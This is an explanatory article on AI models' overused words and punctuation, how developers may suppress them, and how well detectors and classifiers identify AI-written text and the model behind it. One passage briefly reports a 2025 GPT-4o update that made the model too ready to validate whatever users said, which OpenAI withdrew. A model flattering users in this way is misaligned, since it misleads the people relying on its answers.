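*Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers building products on the model, also uses instructions to address the problem. It provides a prompt that tells the model to avoid "slop words", including "delve", "foster", "leverage", "importantly" and "genuinely". The prompt also rules out closing summaries, "X, not Y" contrasts that introduce an alternative nobody asked about, and invented labels such as "exact-head checks". OpenAI says its suggested prompts respond to behaviour it observed in GPT-6 Astra, and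 acknowledges that the model may repeat phrases from one session to the next.

Graphite's September study found that Astra used well-known markers less often than people do, so Astra may not overuse every word on the list. "Delve", for example, may be there only because it is a well-known marker.

In September 2026 OpenAI also made claims about the models themselves in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, which has a section on collaboration style. Wu and colleagues report that the company's note on communication uses side-by-side examples to address stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail. They class the note as goals and selected examples because it doesn't give an overall rate for any habit.

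OpenAI published an instruction against the "X, not Y" construction, yet GPT-6 Sol used it more than five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the research papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues had the models write. The experiment did not cover ordinary chats, where the habit may have declined.

### Anthropic on jargon and mannered prose

Anthropic's claims have held up better. According to Wu and colleagues, the company's release page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), responds to user feedback about opaque phrasing and jargon and says that answers now put the main point earlier. Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, relays praise from early testers, including an engineer at the finance company Ramp who had found wordy, hard-to-follow output the most frustrating thing about leading models and said that Opus 5.5 fixed it. Six days later, in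 *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic said that both new models write more clearly than the previous generation.

Testimonials that a company picks for its own announcement are weak evidence. But Graphite and, separately, Clark and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 writes more plainly than Opus 5, so outsiders have measured something close to the developer's stated aim.

Anthropic has also published an instruction for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released three weeks before Opus 5.5. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a lesson from the training site DAIR.AI Academy, reproduces part of it. The instruction defines mannered prose and gives examples, such as writing "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". A prompting guide from Tabbit quotes a shorter version, "Please remove all mannered prose."

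A definition this precise could also serve as a scoring rule during training, and Opus 5.5 did score 37% lower than Opus 5 for mannered prose. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic used the definition that way.

| | Fixes by instruction | Stated aims for a new model | Measured change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Custom instructions against em dashes; a prompt against "delve", "genuinely" and "X, not Y" | Less stock terminology in GPT-6 Sol and Luna | "X, not Y" 5.6 times as common in GPT-6 Sol as in GPT-5.6 Sol |
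| Anthropic | A prompt against mannered prose in Fable 5.1 | Less jargon and opaque phrasing in Opus 5.5 | Mannered-prose score 37% lower than Opus 5's |

The em dash appears only in the column of instructions, although its use in the models themselves fell far more than mannered prose did.

A developer's system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, can also change what users see. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes the current and earlier system prompts for its consumer Claude apps. It does not do the same for its coding tool, Claude Code. The Haiku 4.5 prompt has versions from 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026. Anyone with dated Claude chats could check whether a habit changed on the day of a new prompt.

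Such instructions probably don't explain Graphite's results. Graphite's own prompt did not mention known markers, and a study of 10,000 articles per model would normally use an API, where the consumer apps' prompts don't apply.

### How to train a phrase out

Antislop, a method Paech and colleagues published in 2025, is one way to deliberately suppress overused language in a model. The model first writes a large number of texts. Software then compares how often words and short phrases appear in those texts and in human writing, and lists the most overused ones. Each model gets a different list because the list comes from its own output.

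The model then writes again while a program checks for listed phrases. When one appears, the program goes back to the token (a word or piece of a word) that began it, makes that token less likely, and has the model choose again. If the model has written "a woman named Elara", the program returns to the point just after "named". On its own, this method changes only the text being generated, so the model will return to its habit once the program stops.

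Every correction produces a training example that contains the position in the text, the habitual token and some acceptable alternatives. Training raises the alternatives' scores above the habitual token's at that position. It also penalises changes to the scores of other tokens, which keeps the rest of the model's vocabulary roughly as it was.

The method did little harm to Gemma 3 12B's writing quality because it acts on a single token. Ordinary DPO compares whole answers, so rejecting a story about Elara also teaches the model to avoid whatever else was in that story. Paech and colleagues found that DPO removed fewer of the unwanted phrases and did more harm to the writing. Banning tokens outright is even cruder, because the token that begins "Elara" may also begin names that aren't overused.

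Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses anything similar, but the experiment suggests that a developer could make a famous word almost vanish without otherwise changing the prose in obvious ways.

### What each explanation predicts

If developers suppressed a list of expressions, the famous markers on it should become much rarer, perhaps rarer than in human writing, because a rule against a word also discourages its ordinary uses. Expressions not on the list would stay as common as before, except for close substitutes, which would become more common.

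If user feedback explains the decline, the words that fade should be the ones people notice and dislike, whether or not anyone has documented them. The decline would come after complaints or lower ratings, and might continue over several releases as each new round of ratings adds to the effect. If the cause is drift, famous words should be no more likely to decline than others. Some expressions should rise and others fall, including many that nobody has remarked on, and the changes should coincide with new data or training methods.

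| | Famous markers | Obscure markers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Sharp fall, possibly to below the human rate | Little change, except in substitutes | First release trained after the decision |
| User feedback | Fall for as long as raters object | Fall if they belong to a style that people dislike | After complaints, perhaps over several releases |
| Drift | Some rise, some fall | Some rise, some fall | With new data or methods |

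These predictions overlap more than the table suggests. One might think that only a ban could cut a habit by 99%, for example, but ratings could do it too. In the standard account of RLHF, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of exp(reward difference ÷ β). Suppose that β is 0.1 and that each place where a model might use an em dash is a separate choice. Opus 5.5 uses the dash about one 195th as often as Opus 5 did, and

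**195 ≈ exp(0.53 ÷ 0.1)**

A reward difference of 0.53 corresponds to raters choosing the version without the dash 63% of the time. Juzek and Ward's participants in India passed over abstracts that opened with "delve" about 58% of the time. By the same formula, that preference would make the word about 25 times rarer. Real training may not reduce it that much, but the size of a decline clearly can't establish what caused it.

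The level at which the fall stops is a little more informative. Raters who object only to too many dashes would stop penalising them once the model used them about as often as people do, while raters who take any dash as a sign of AI would drive the rate towards zero. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that public perceptions could lag behind model releases. If so, raters might keep penalising dashes long after the model had stopped overusing them.

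The best-known markers became famous because some earlier model used them at extreme rates. If rates changed at random from one release to the next, words picked for being extreme would tend to become less so, just as very tall parents tend to have somewhat shorter children. Drift would therefore also produce a decline in the best-known markers as a group. A fair test would check whether obscure expressions that the old model overused just as much declined less than the famous ones. Graphite has released the data needed for this test, at least for its own ten models.

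### "Delve"

The word's decline in papers during the first months was probably due to authors deleting it, but newer models have dropped it too. There is some evidence that user feedback caused the change in the models. The experiment in India suggests that at least some raters disliked the word, although none of the models in question were trained on those participants' feedback.

Researchers had singled out both "delve" and "underscore" by 2024, so a developer working from their lists would presumably have removed both at about the same time. But Wikipedia's editors place "delve" only in the GPT-4 period and keep "underscore" on their list until mid-2025. "Delve" was also far more notorious than "underscore" outside universities. Its earlier decline fits pressure from ordinary users, or a developer that paid more attention to them than to linguists.

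Drift may also have contributed. "Endeavor" and "signify" rose and fell in papers along with "delve", though neither was notorious. A company that changed its example answers could have reduced its model's use of all three words at once, but raters who had tired of inflated prose in general might have had the same effect.

OpenAI's prompt for GPT-6 shows that the company considered "delve" undesirable by 2026, but it can't establish that OpenAI trained the word out of an earlier model. If OpenAI had done so, it would have less need to tell programmers how to forbid the word.

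### The em dash

In a June 2026 interview for *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal said that OpenAI's models had become better at obeying requests to avoid the dash but that their default behaviour had hardly changed. Ocal attributed this to the training data, which had not changed and gave high scores to accomplished authors who like dashes, but offered no counts. About a month later, The Economist's test found that ChatGPT used fewer em dashes than people, and in September GPT-6 Astra's rate was 88% below the human rate.

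If the underlying data did stay the same, later training must have overridden its effect. The dash has nearly disappeared from two companies' flagship models, which makes it hard to believe that companies like it as a watermark showing how popular their products are, a possibility Ocal also raised.

Claude is the more revealing case because Opus 5 already used the dash about as often as human writers, so there was no excess to correct. The next release moved closer to human writing in its overall word use and its mannered-prose score, but its dash use fell far below the human rate. Random drift could do that to some punctuation mark, but it would be quite a coincidence for Claude and OpenAI's models both to lose the most notorious one within a few months of each other.

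An accident in data cleaning could still produce a fall this large. Programs that clean training text sometimes replace unusual characters, and if one of them turned long dashes into short ones, the next model would have few long dashes to imitate. If Opus 5.5's articles used short dashes where earlier models used long ones, the likely cause would be such a clean-up or a ban on that one character, since raters who dislike dashes would probably dislike short ones too.

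Druck suspects that developers test for well-known markers and try to remove them, though he told Franzen that this was a guess. The rise of "X, not Y" in the GPT line gives his guess some support. Readers complain about these contrasts too, so if ratings alone drove the changes, contrasts would probably have declined along with the dash. A developer that searched for habits to suppress would remove the dashes but miss many of the contrasts, because a program can find every em dash, whereas contrasts take many forms and often serve a purpose. When Boggia's software searched human text for contrasts, it mostly caught ordinary uses of "but".

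This argument depends on raters minding contrasts as much as dashes, and they may not. A dash is easy to spot, but the two researchers who labelled uses of "rather than" rarely agreed on which ones were annoying.

### "Goblin"

OpenAI has explained that a reward unintentionally made the word common, and that the company then took deliberate steps to remove it. Users had complained before those steps, so someone who saw only the dates of the complaints and the later decline would have had as much reason to credit user feedback as suppression. Both explanations predict a decline after people object. The same is true of jargon in Opus 5.5, where Anthropic heard complaints and then released a model that wrote more plainly. Anthropic could have written a rule against jargon, collected ratings from people who dislike it, or both.

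User complaints and scores can also conflict. OpenAI's reward signal favoured creature words in the same months that users were objecting to them. Wu and colleagues describe another failure, in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model too ready to validate whatever users told it. OpenAI's standard tests and preference signals did not detect the problem, and the company withdrew the update. "User feedback" thus covers at least two processes, and people who quickly compare two answers may still prefer the one with a habit that would annoy them in long use.

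The goblin case also shows that timing is a less reliable sign of suppression than it seems. GPT-5.5 used the goblin words more than GPT-5.4 had, because OpenAI had begun training it before finding what caused the habit. When a habit keeps growing for one more release, the company may already be planning to remove it.

### Expressions nobody complained about

Most of the turnover in Graphite's lists looks like drift. Opus 5.5 uses "dependable" 23 times as often as people do and "adds another layer" 27 times as often. It also uses "the most powerful" 24 times as often as Astra does. Franzen reports that Astra uses "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5. It seems unlikely that developers aimed for any of these differences or that raters asked for them.

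The totals also limit how much suppression can explain. From Opus 4 to Opus 5, the combined strength of the familiar markers fell by about 50% and the count of all markers by about 29%. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, both fell only slightly, and the em dash was almost the only familiar marker to fall much. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but if Anthropic worked against the familiar markers as a group, most of the effect came before Opus 5.5.

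"Is genuinely", which became far rarer between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, is hard to classify as an obscure phrase because "genuinely" is on OpenAI's list of words to avoid. Developers can also count words in their own models' output and may know about habits that the public has not noticed, so a sharp fall in an obscure expression could still be due to suppression.

Pressure for shorter answers is one possible source of drift. OpenAI says that Astra got stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. A Hacker News user cited by Wu and colleagues found Astra's wording denser than earlier GPT models' and guessed that the reason was to save tokens. Some of the known changes would fit this explanation. "Need not", which Astra favours, is shorter than "does not need to", and a label like "exact-head checks" replaces a whole phrase with two words. But "rather than" saves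 nothing over a plain statement, and nobody has tested the idea by training two models that differ only in how strongly the developer rewards brevity.

### What the developers have not disclosed

OpenAI has published no figure for how often ChatGPT obeys a request to avoid em dashes, and it hasn't explained why Astra uses so few of them without being asked. OpenAI's account of the goblins is the only one in which a developer traces a word to a particular reward, and the training data behind it is private. Anthropic has not said how it made Opus 5.5 plainer or whether it meant to remove the em dash. Its system card includes a score for excessive praise, agreement and apology. Wu and colleagues report that this score fell from 1.77 to 1.60 on a ten-point scale, but it measures flattery and is weak evidence about vocabulary.

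Other companies publish less about their models' verbal habits. According to Wu and colleagues, Google's documents for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash include assessments of tone only for refusals, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.7 includes no general measure of verbal habits. Xiaomi published a detailed diagnosis of repetition in its model, but it counted repeated calls to software tools, not catchphrases.

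The most useful disclosure would be a simple count of em dashes in the preference data behind a single release. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If the rejected answers contained clearly more em dashes per word, human or automated raters had been marking the dash down. If the rates were equal, those comparisons would not have trained the model to drop it, and the cause would have to be the example answers, a separate reward or a filter.

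## Detecting AI text and naming the model behind it

Studies of published text count words across thousands of documents. A teacher or a journal editor usually has one document and wants to know whether a model wrote it. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a single word deserves:

**odds after = odds before × (chance of the word in AI text ÷ chance of the word in human text)**

Suppose an editor has reason to think a model wrote 20% of submissions. Before the editor reads any of them, the odds that a given one is AI-written are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

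| How likely the word is in AI text, compared with human text | Odds after | Probability of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as likely | 5 | 83% |
| Twice as likely | 0.5 | 33% |
| 29% less likely | 0.18 | 15% |

The last row shows an outdated marker. In Graphite's test, GPT-6 Astra used the well-known markers 29% less often than people did. Seeing such a word would make an editor with an old list more suspicious, although it is now weak evidence of a human author.

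The base rate of AI text matters as much as the word. If models wrote only 2% of submissions, a submission containing a word 20 times as likely to appear in AI text as in human text would have just a 29% chance of being AI-written.

Finding a second marker word adds little evidence if it usually accompanies the first. In 2024, more than half of the papers that contained "delve" also contained "underscore". If a word appears in 10% of AI texts and 0.5% of human ones, finding it multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 20. Two such words would raise the odds from 0.25 to 100, but only if they appeared independently. The absence of a marker is also weak evidence. Not finding a word with these frequencies lowers the probability only from 20% to 18%.

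### Estimates for a whole literature

Researchers can estimate how much of a literature was written with a model's help without classifying each paper, but the estimate still depends on how often people and models use certain marker words. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted 38 such words in the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026. They estimate that authors used a model in writing 20% of papers in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Their definition of assistance includes having a model correct the grammar of one section.

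Over the same years, the marker words became a weaker sign of AI assistance. According to the fitted model, assisted papers used them at 3.5 times the human rate in early 2023 and at 1.5 times by 2026. Estimates based on a fixed word list can therefore mislead. At a ratio of 3.5, a 20% share of assisted papers raises the average to 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 times the human rate, while at a ratio of 1.5, even an 87% share raises it only to 1.44. A researcher who still assumed a ratio of 3.5 would estimate that 87% share at 17% and report a slight decline. A lower bound like that of Kobak and colleagues would remain valid but fall further below the true share.

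Saad and Ting avoid this by letting the excess change over time. Their model gives each paper an expected number of marker words:

**paper without a model: length × human rate**

**paper with a model: length × human rate × excess**

The human rate varies by subject and date, and real counts scatter around the expected number. Many papers with a slight excess can produce the same total as a few papers with a strong one. To tell these apart, the researchers searched for papers in which the authors said they had used a model. They found 392 and used them to estimate the excess in each quarter.

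Nobody can observe the human rate since ChatGPT's release, so Saad and Ting ran the model under three assumptions about how that rate changed after 2020. Extending the upward trend from before 2020 gives 54% for 2025, with a statistical range of 46% to 62%. Holding the human rate at its 2020 level gives about 80%, because every later increase then counts as language model use. Assuming the rate drifted like ordinary words such as "galaxy" and "observed" gives a figure between the two.

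The papers with declarations are another weak point in the estimate. If authors who declare that they used a model use twice as many marker words as those who used one without declaring it, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 points. If they use half as many, it falls by 4. Only 0.81% of papers in 2025 contained a declaration, and almost all declarations mention help with grammar, clarity or language.

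The marker words may also have faded less than it seems. Saad and Ting put their rate across all papers in 2026 at about 2.5 times the background. But if assisted papers used these words at only 1.5 times the human rate, the average across all papers could not exceed 1.5 times that rate, even if everyone used a language model. The two figures are consistent if the 2.5 is relative to the years before 2020 and the 1.5 is relative to a human rate assumed to have risen by about three-quarters since then. Some of the fading would then come from that assumption rather than from changes in authors or language models.

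The study's most useful contribution to method is its checks on ordinary words. The researchers tested neutral astronomy words by counting the papers that contained a word at least once, as many earlier studies did. This gave an apparent AI share of 51%, when it should have given zero. Papers had grown longer, from a median of about 4,500 words to 6,400, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. Saad and Ting's own model produced a similar error, an apparent share of 57%, when they removed the declared papers.

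The borrowed word list probably also misses some model use. The researchers chose 34 words from the astronomy papers themselves, using only papers from 2024 or earlier, and 32 of those words were still clearly elevated in 2025 and 2026. In a quicker version of the analysis, this list put the estimate for 2025 at 80%, compared with 67% for the borrowed one.

Any projected baseline becomes less reliable the further it is extended. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* applied Kobak and colleagues' projection rule to years before language models, when the correct result was zero, and got results of up to 3.3 percentage points. The rule gave 4.4 points for 2024, not much more than that possible error, but 16.8 points for 2026.

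Changes in human writing can inflate estimates of how much text language models wrote. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method as if language models had spread after 2010, so its only examples of human writing were abstracts from that year. The method attributed 2.3% of the sentences in abstracts from 2010 to a model, and 15.1% of those from 2020, though people had written practically all of them.

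### How trained detectors differ from word lists

A word list is limited to the words its compiler thought to include. A trained detector learns from thousands of texts labelled as human or AI which features separate the two, including combinations of words and word order. It gives each new text a score, and the developer picks a threshold, often one that only 1% of human texts exceed. That 1% is the false positive rate, and the share of AI texts above the threshold is the detection rate.

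Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested both a neural detector and a simpler one that adds up the evidence from every common word in a sentence:

**score = Σ [ *x* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ]**

The simple detector applies Bayes' rule to a whole vocabulary, treating the words as independent. For each word, *p* is the chance that it appears in an AI sentence, *q* is the chance that it appears in a human one, and *x* is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. When trained on the release they were tested on, the simple detector typically caught 93% of AI abstracts and the neural one caught 99.9%.

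### Tests on releases that detectors had not seen

Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model releases from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to bullet points and then expanded those into a new abstract. The researchers trained detectors on a company's earlier releases and tested them on its next one, as happens when a new model appears before anyone can collect its output.

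For 18 of the 20 releases that had a predecessor, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewritten abstracts. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026.

| Share of rewritten abstracts caught | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Neural detector trained on the same release | 100% | 97.4% |
| Neural detector trained on earlier releases | 26.6% | 3.8% |
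| Word-frequency detector trained on earlier releases | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector | 93.5% | 20.2% |

The first three rows allow 1% false positives. Pangram uses its own threshold, and it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

The neural detector trained on earlier releases detects only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer text, which makes both its flags and its clean results nearly useless. If 20% of submissions were AI-written, all with Muse-Glimmer, a flag would raise the probability that a submission was AI-written from 20% to 49%. With a detection rate of 99.9%, a flag would raise it to 96%. A clean result at the 3.8% rate would lower the probability only to 19.5%.

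The failures were linked to changes in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of every pair of releases using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. The further apart two releases were, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two releases furthest from their nearest predecessors. This doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, but it fits the turnover of marker words between releases. Anyone can check for this risk before trusting an old detector by measuring word frequencies in a sample of the new model's output.

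Age alone was a poor guide to whether a detector would work. A detector trained on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the abstracts rewritten by Meta's Llama 3.3, from the same month, but one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of those rewritten by GPT-5.4. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models also failed on older text, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's abstracts. Replacing old training data with new can therefore leave a detector unable to recognise text from 2023, much of which is still in circulation.

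To cover every release at once, the researchers ran 23 detectors and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught nearly all the AI abstracts but also flagged 11.9% of the human ones. The false positive rate would have been about 21% if the detectors' mistakes had been independent. A single detector trained on text from all 23 releases kept false positives near 1%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts even though its training data included others by that model.

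Commercial detectors have also missed AI text. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts the model rewrote. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or the style of their prompt might explain the gap. Pangram's performance improved greatly after an update in May.

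### Why other tests look better

Detectors did much better in several recent tests. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models. Desai and colleagues found that a newer version, Pangram 4.1, detected 96.7% of documents whose ideas and prose both came from AI, with no false positives.

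The task accounts for some of the difference. A model that rewrites a scientist's abstract keeps the content and often the technical phrasing, whereas a model that writes an article from scratch chooses both. Nakajima and Mizuno's results support this. In a smaller trial with 500 abstracts, detectors trained on the right release typically caught 97% of those that a model had rebuilt from bullet points, but only 76% when the prompt asked the model to improve the clarity and coherence of the author's text.

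The choice of measure also matters, because a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch little AI text at a strict threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one, so guessing would give 0.5. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained a detector on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on five open models that weren't in its training data. On the same kind of question, its AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, a public detector called RADAR had an AUROC of 0.898 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but caught only 17% of that model's abstracts at a 1% false positive rate.

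*Detecting the Machine* found that detectors struggled more with a new kind of text than with a new model. One detector's score fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 when the questions came from a different collection. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors transferred well among several GPT models. In *LLMTrace* (2025), newer models were, if anything, easier to detect than older ones, probably because the training data contained more text from models like them.

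These findings are compatible. A new release causes little trouble if its text resembles that of models the detector was trained on. Most releases fit this description, and a test that happens to include only such releases will make detectors look dependable. The problem appears only when a test includes a release whose text is less familiar, such as GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer.

### False positives

In tests, the best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period when there should have been almost no AI text, and it flagged two. A free detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%. Readers therefore need to know which detector flagged a text to judge the result.

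Small tests cannot establish such low false positive rates. A detector that makes no errors on 200 human texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 1.5%. The rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted by applicants before ChatGPT existed. Both made very few errors when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

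Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors more often mistook non-native English speakers' writing for AI text. In their own test, Pangram misclassified 45% of the rewritten health abstracts as human, compared with 27% of those in the social sciences.

### People who recognise ChatGPT's style

Some people are very good at detecting AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired native English speakers to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half written by people and half by a model given the same headline. Four participants who rarely or never used a chatbot for writing did about as well as chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, but were highly confident in their answers.

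Five others often used chatbots for writing or editing. They caught an average of 93% of the articles by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles. But the five were not a random sample of frequent users, because the researchers recruited four of them after the first did so well. The researchers also paid them to write a paragraph explaining each decision, so a tired teacher with 60 essays to grade might not do as well.

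The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other clue. It was also the riskiest clue when the model changed. The expert who relied on it most caught 29 of 30 GPT-4o articles and flagged no human ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that expert caught 24 of 30 articles and wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human ones. Three other experts who also had not used Claude before each caught at least 29 of the 30. They also considered other clues, such as whether the quotations sounded like real speech.

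OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, and none of the experts had seen its writing before. By majority vote, they still identified 29 of its 30 articles as AI-generated. But one expert, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, caught only five of the 30, compared with 26 of the 30 by GPT-4o.

When the experts mistook a human-written article for AI text, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, usually because the article contained a word such as "delve" or "crucial". The study tested models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether people who learned ChatGPT's style then can still recognise the models of late 2026.

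### Which model wrote it?

In attribution, a classifier identifies which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

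They then altered the answers to find out which features gave the models away, and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, such as bold text and lists | 73.1% |
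| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The result for shuffled words is the best evidence that lexical fingerprints can identify a model without grammar or layout. Even a simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT's answers stood out for "certainly" and "such as", and Claude's for "according to the text". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other models did.

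Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrased answers that models also differ in what they write about. That result is ambiguous because a paraphrase can keep many of the original words, but the Chinese translations support the same conclusion. They trained a new classifier for each change to the text, so the table shows how much identifying information remains after each change. A classifier trained only on original answers might do much worse on paraphrased ones.

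A classifier of this kind can name only the models it was trained to recognize. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. Models trained on the same examples can also be hard to tell apart. The classifier distinguished two open models with 96.5% accuracy, but with only 59.8% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) after the researchers fine-tuned both base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Text labelled "ChatGPT" may therefore come from a model the classifier wasn't trained on, or from one that was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

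### Newer models were harder to tell apart

Geng and colleagues used similar classifiers to identify which model had rewritten each abstract for *Beyond Via*. One test used an older model from each of the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families, and another used a newer model from each. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Classifier | Detailed prompt: older models | Detailed prompt: newer models | Short prompt: older models | Short prompt: newer models |
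|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.6% | 63.0% | 73.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-2 | 78.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| T5 | 72.8% | 57.3% | 70.9% | 63.5% |

All of these figures are well below Sun and colleagues' 97.1%. Rewriting an abstract gives a model less freedom than answering an open request, and Geng and colleagues had only 2,000 abstracts. They also report the best result from several settings, so the real accuracy may be even lower.

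Accuracy was lower for the newer models with every classifier and both prompts, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the models are becoming more alike. But the older four came out over about two and a half years, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the newer four within five months of each other. Some of the older models may have been easy to tell apart because they belonged to different generations.

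The pairs of models don't all converge, either. With the detailed prompt, BERT's accuracy at telling DeepSeek from Claude fell from 93.4% to 70.9%. It stayed at about 90% for GPT and Gemini, and rose from 76.9% to 83.8% for DeepSeek and Gemini.

Another test included human abstracts and had seven possible answers. The classifiers misclassified between 16% and 31% of the real abstracts as AI text. The researchers considered this error rate too high for estimating model use in real papers and went back to word frequencies.

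### Separating releases within a family

The same seven-way test included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano as separate classes, and the best classifier recognised 87%, 81% and 76% of their abstracts respectively. It did worse on DeepSeek (49%) and Claude (58%), perhaps because each of those labels covered several releases. A classifier can therefore distinguish releases from one company, at least when they come from different generations and it has examples of each. Accuracy would probably be lower for two releases from the same summer, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 nano are almost three years apart.

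Sun and colleagues tried a harder case, telling apart four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which belong to the same generation. The classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy was only 63% between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, but 85.5% between the 14-billion and 72-billion versions.

### Old lists and changing names

Marker lists and detector accuracy figures are only useful with a date and the names of the models they cover. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno tested it, so their results apply to a version that is no longer available. A journal that relies on the replacement needs a new test that includes text from older models.

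Model names cause similar trouble. Some OpenAI names always point to the latest version, and Nakajima and Mizuno left these out because the company can change the model behind them at any time. Geng and colleagues could not request a particular release from DeepSeek's own service, so they had to work out from the documentation that they were using V3.2, and they got the older models from Alibaba's servers.

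These limits matter most when a verdict has consequences. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one track and rejected 178 of about 970 submissions (18.4%) without review. A false positive rate of 1% could mean up to ten wrongly rejected papers. At the rate Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, one in 5,000, there would probably be none. Saad and Ting's model produces a probability for every astronomy paper, but they did not publish these probabilities because they had calibrated the model for the literature as a whole.

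A single word can cast suspicion on human writers, and it can stop identifying AI text when a new model is released. Suppose a model wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a word appears in 10% of the AI essays and 0.5% of the human ones. A teacher who questions everyone who used the word will question 20 students who submitted AI text and four who did not. If all 200 AI essays instead come from a new release that uses the word 29% less often than people do, the teacher will probably catch at most one of them and still question the four innocent students.
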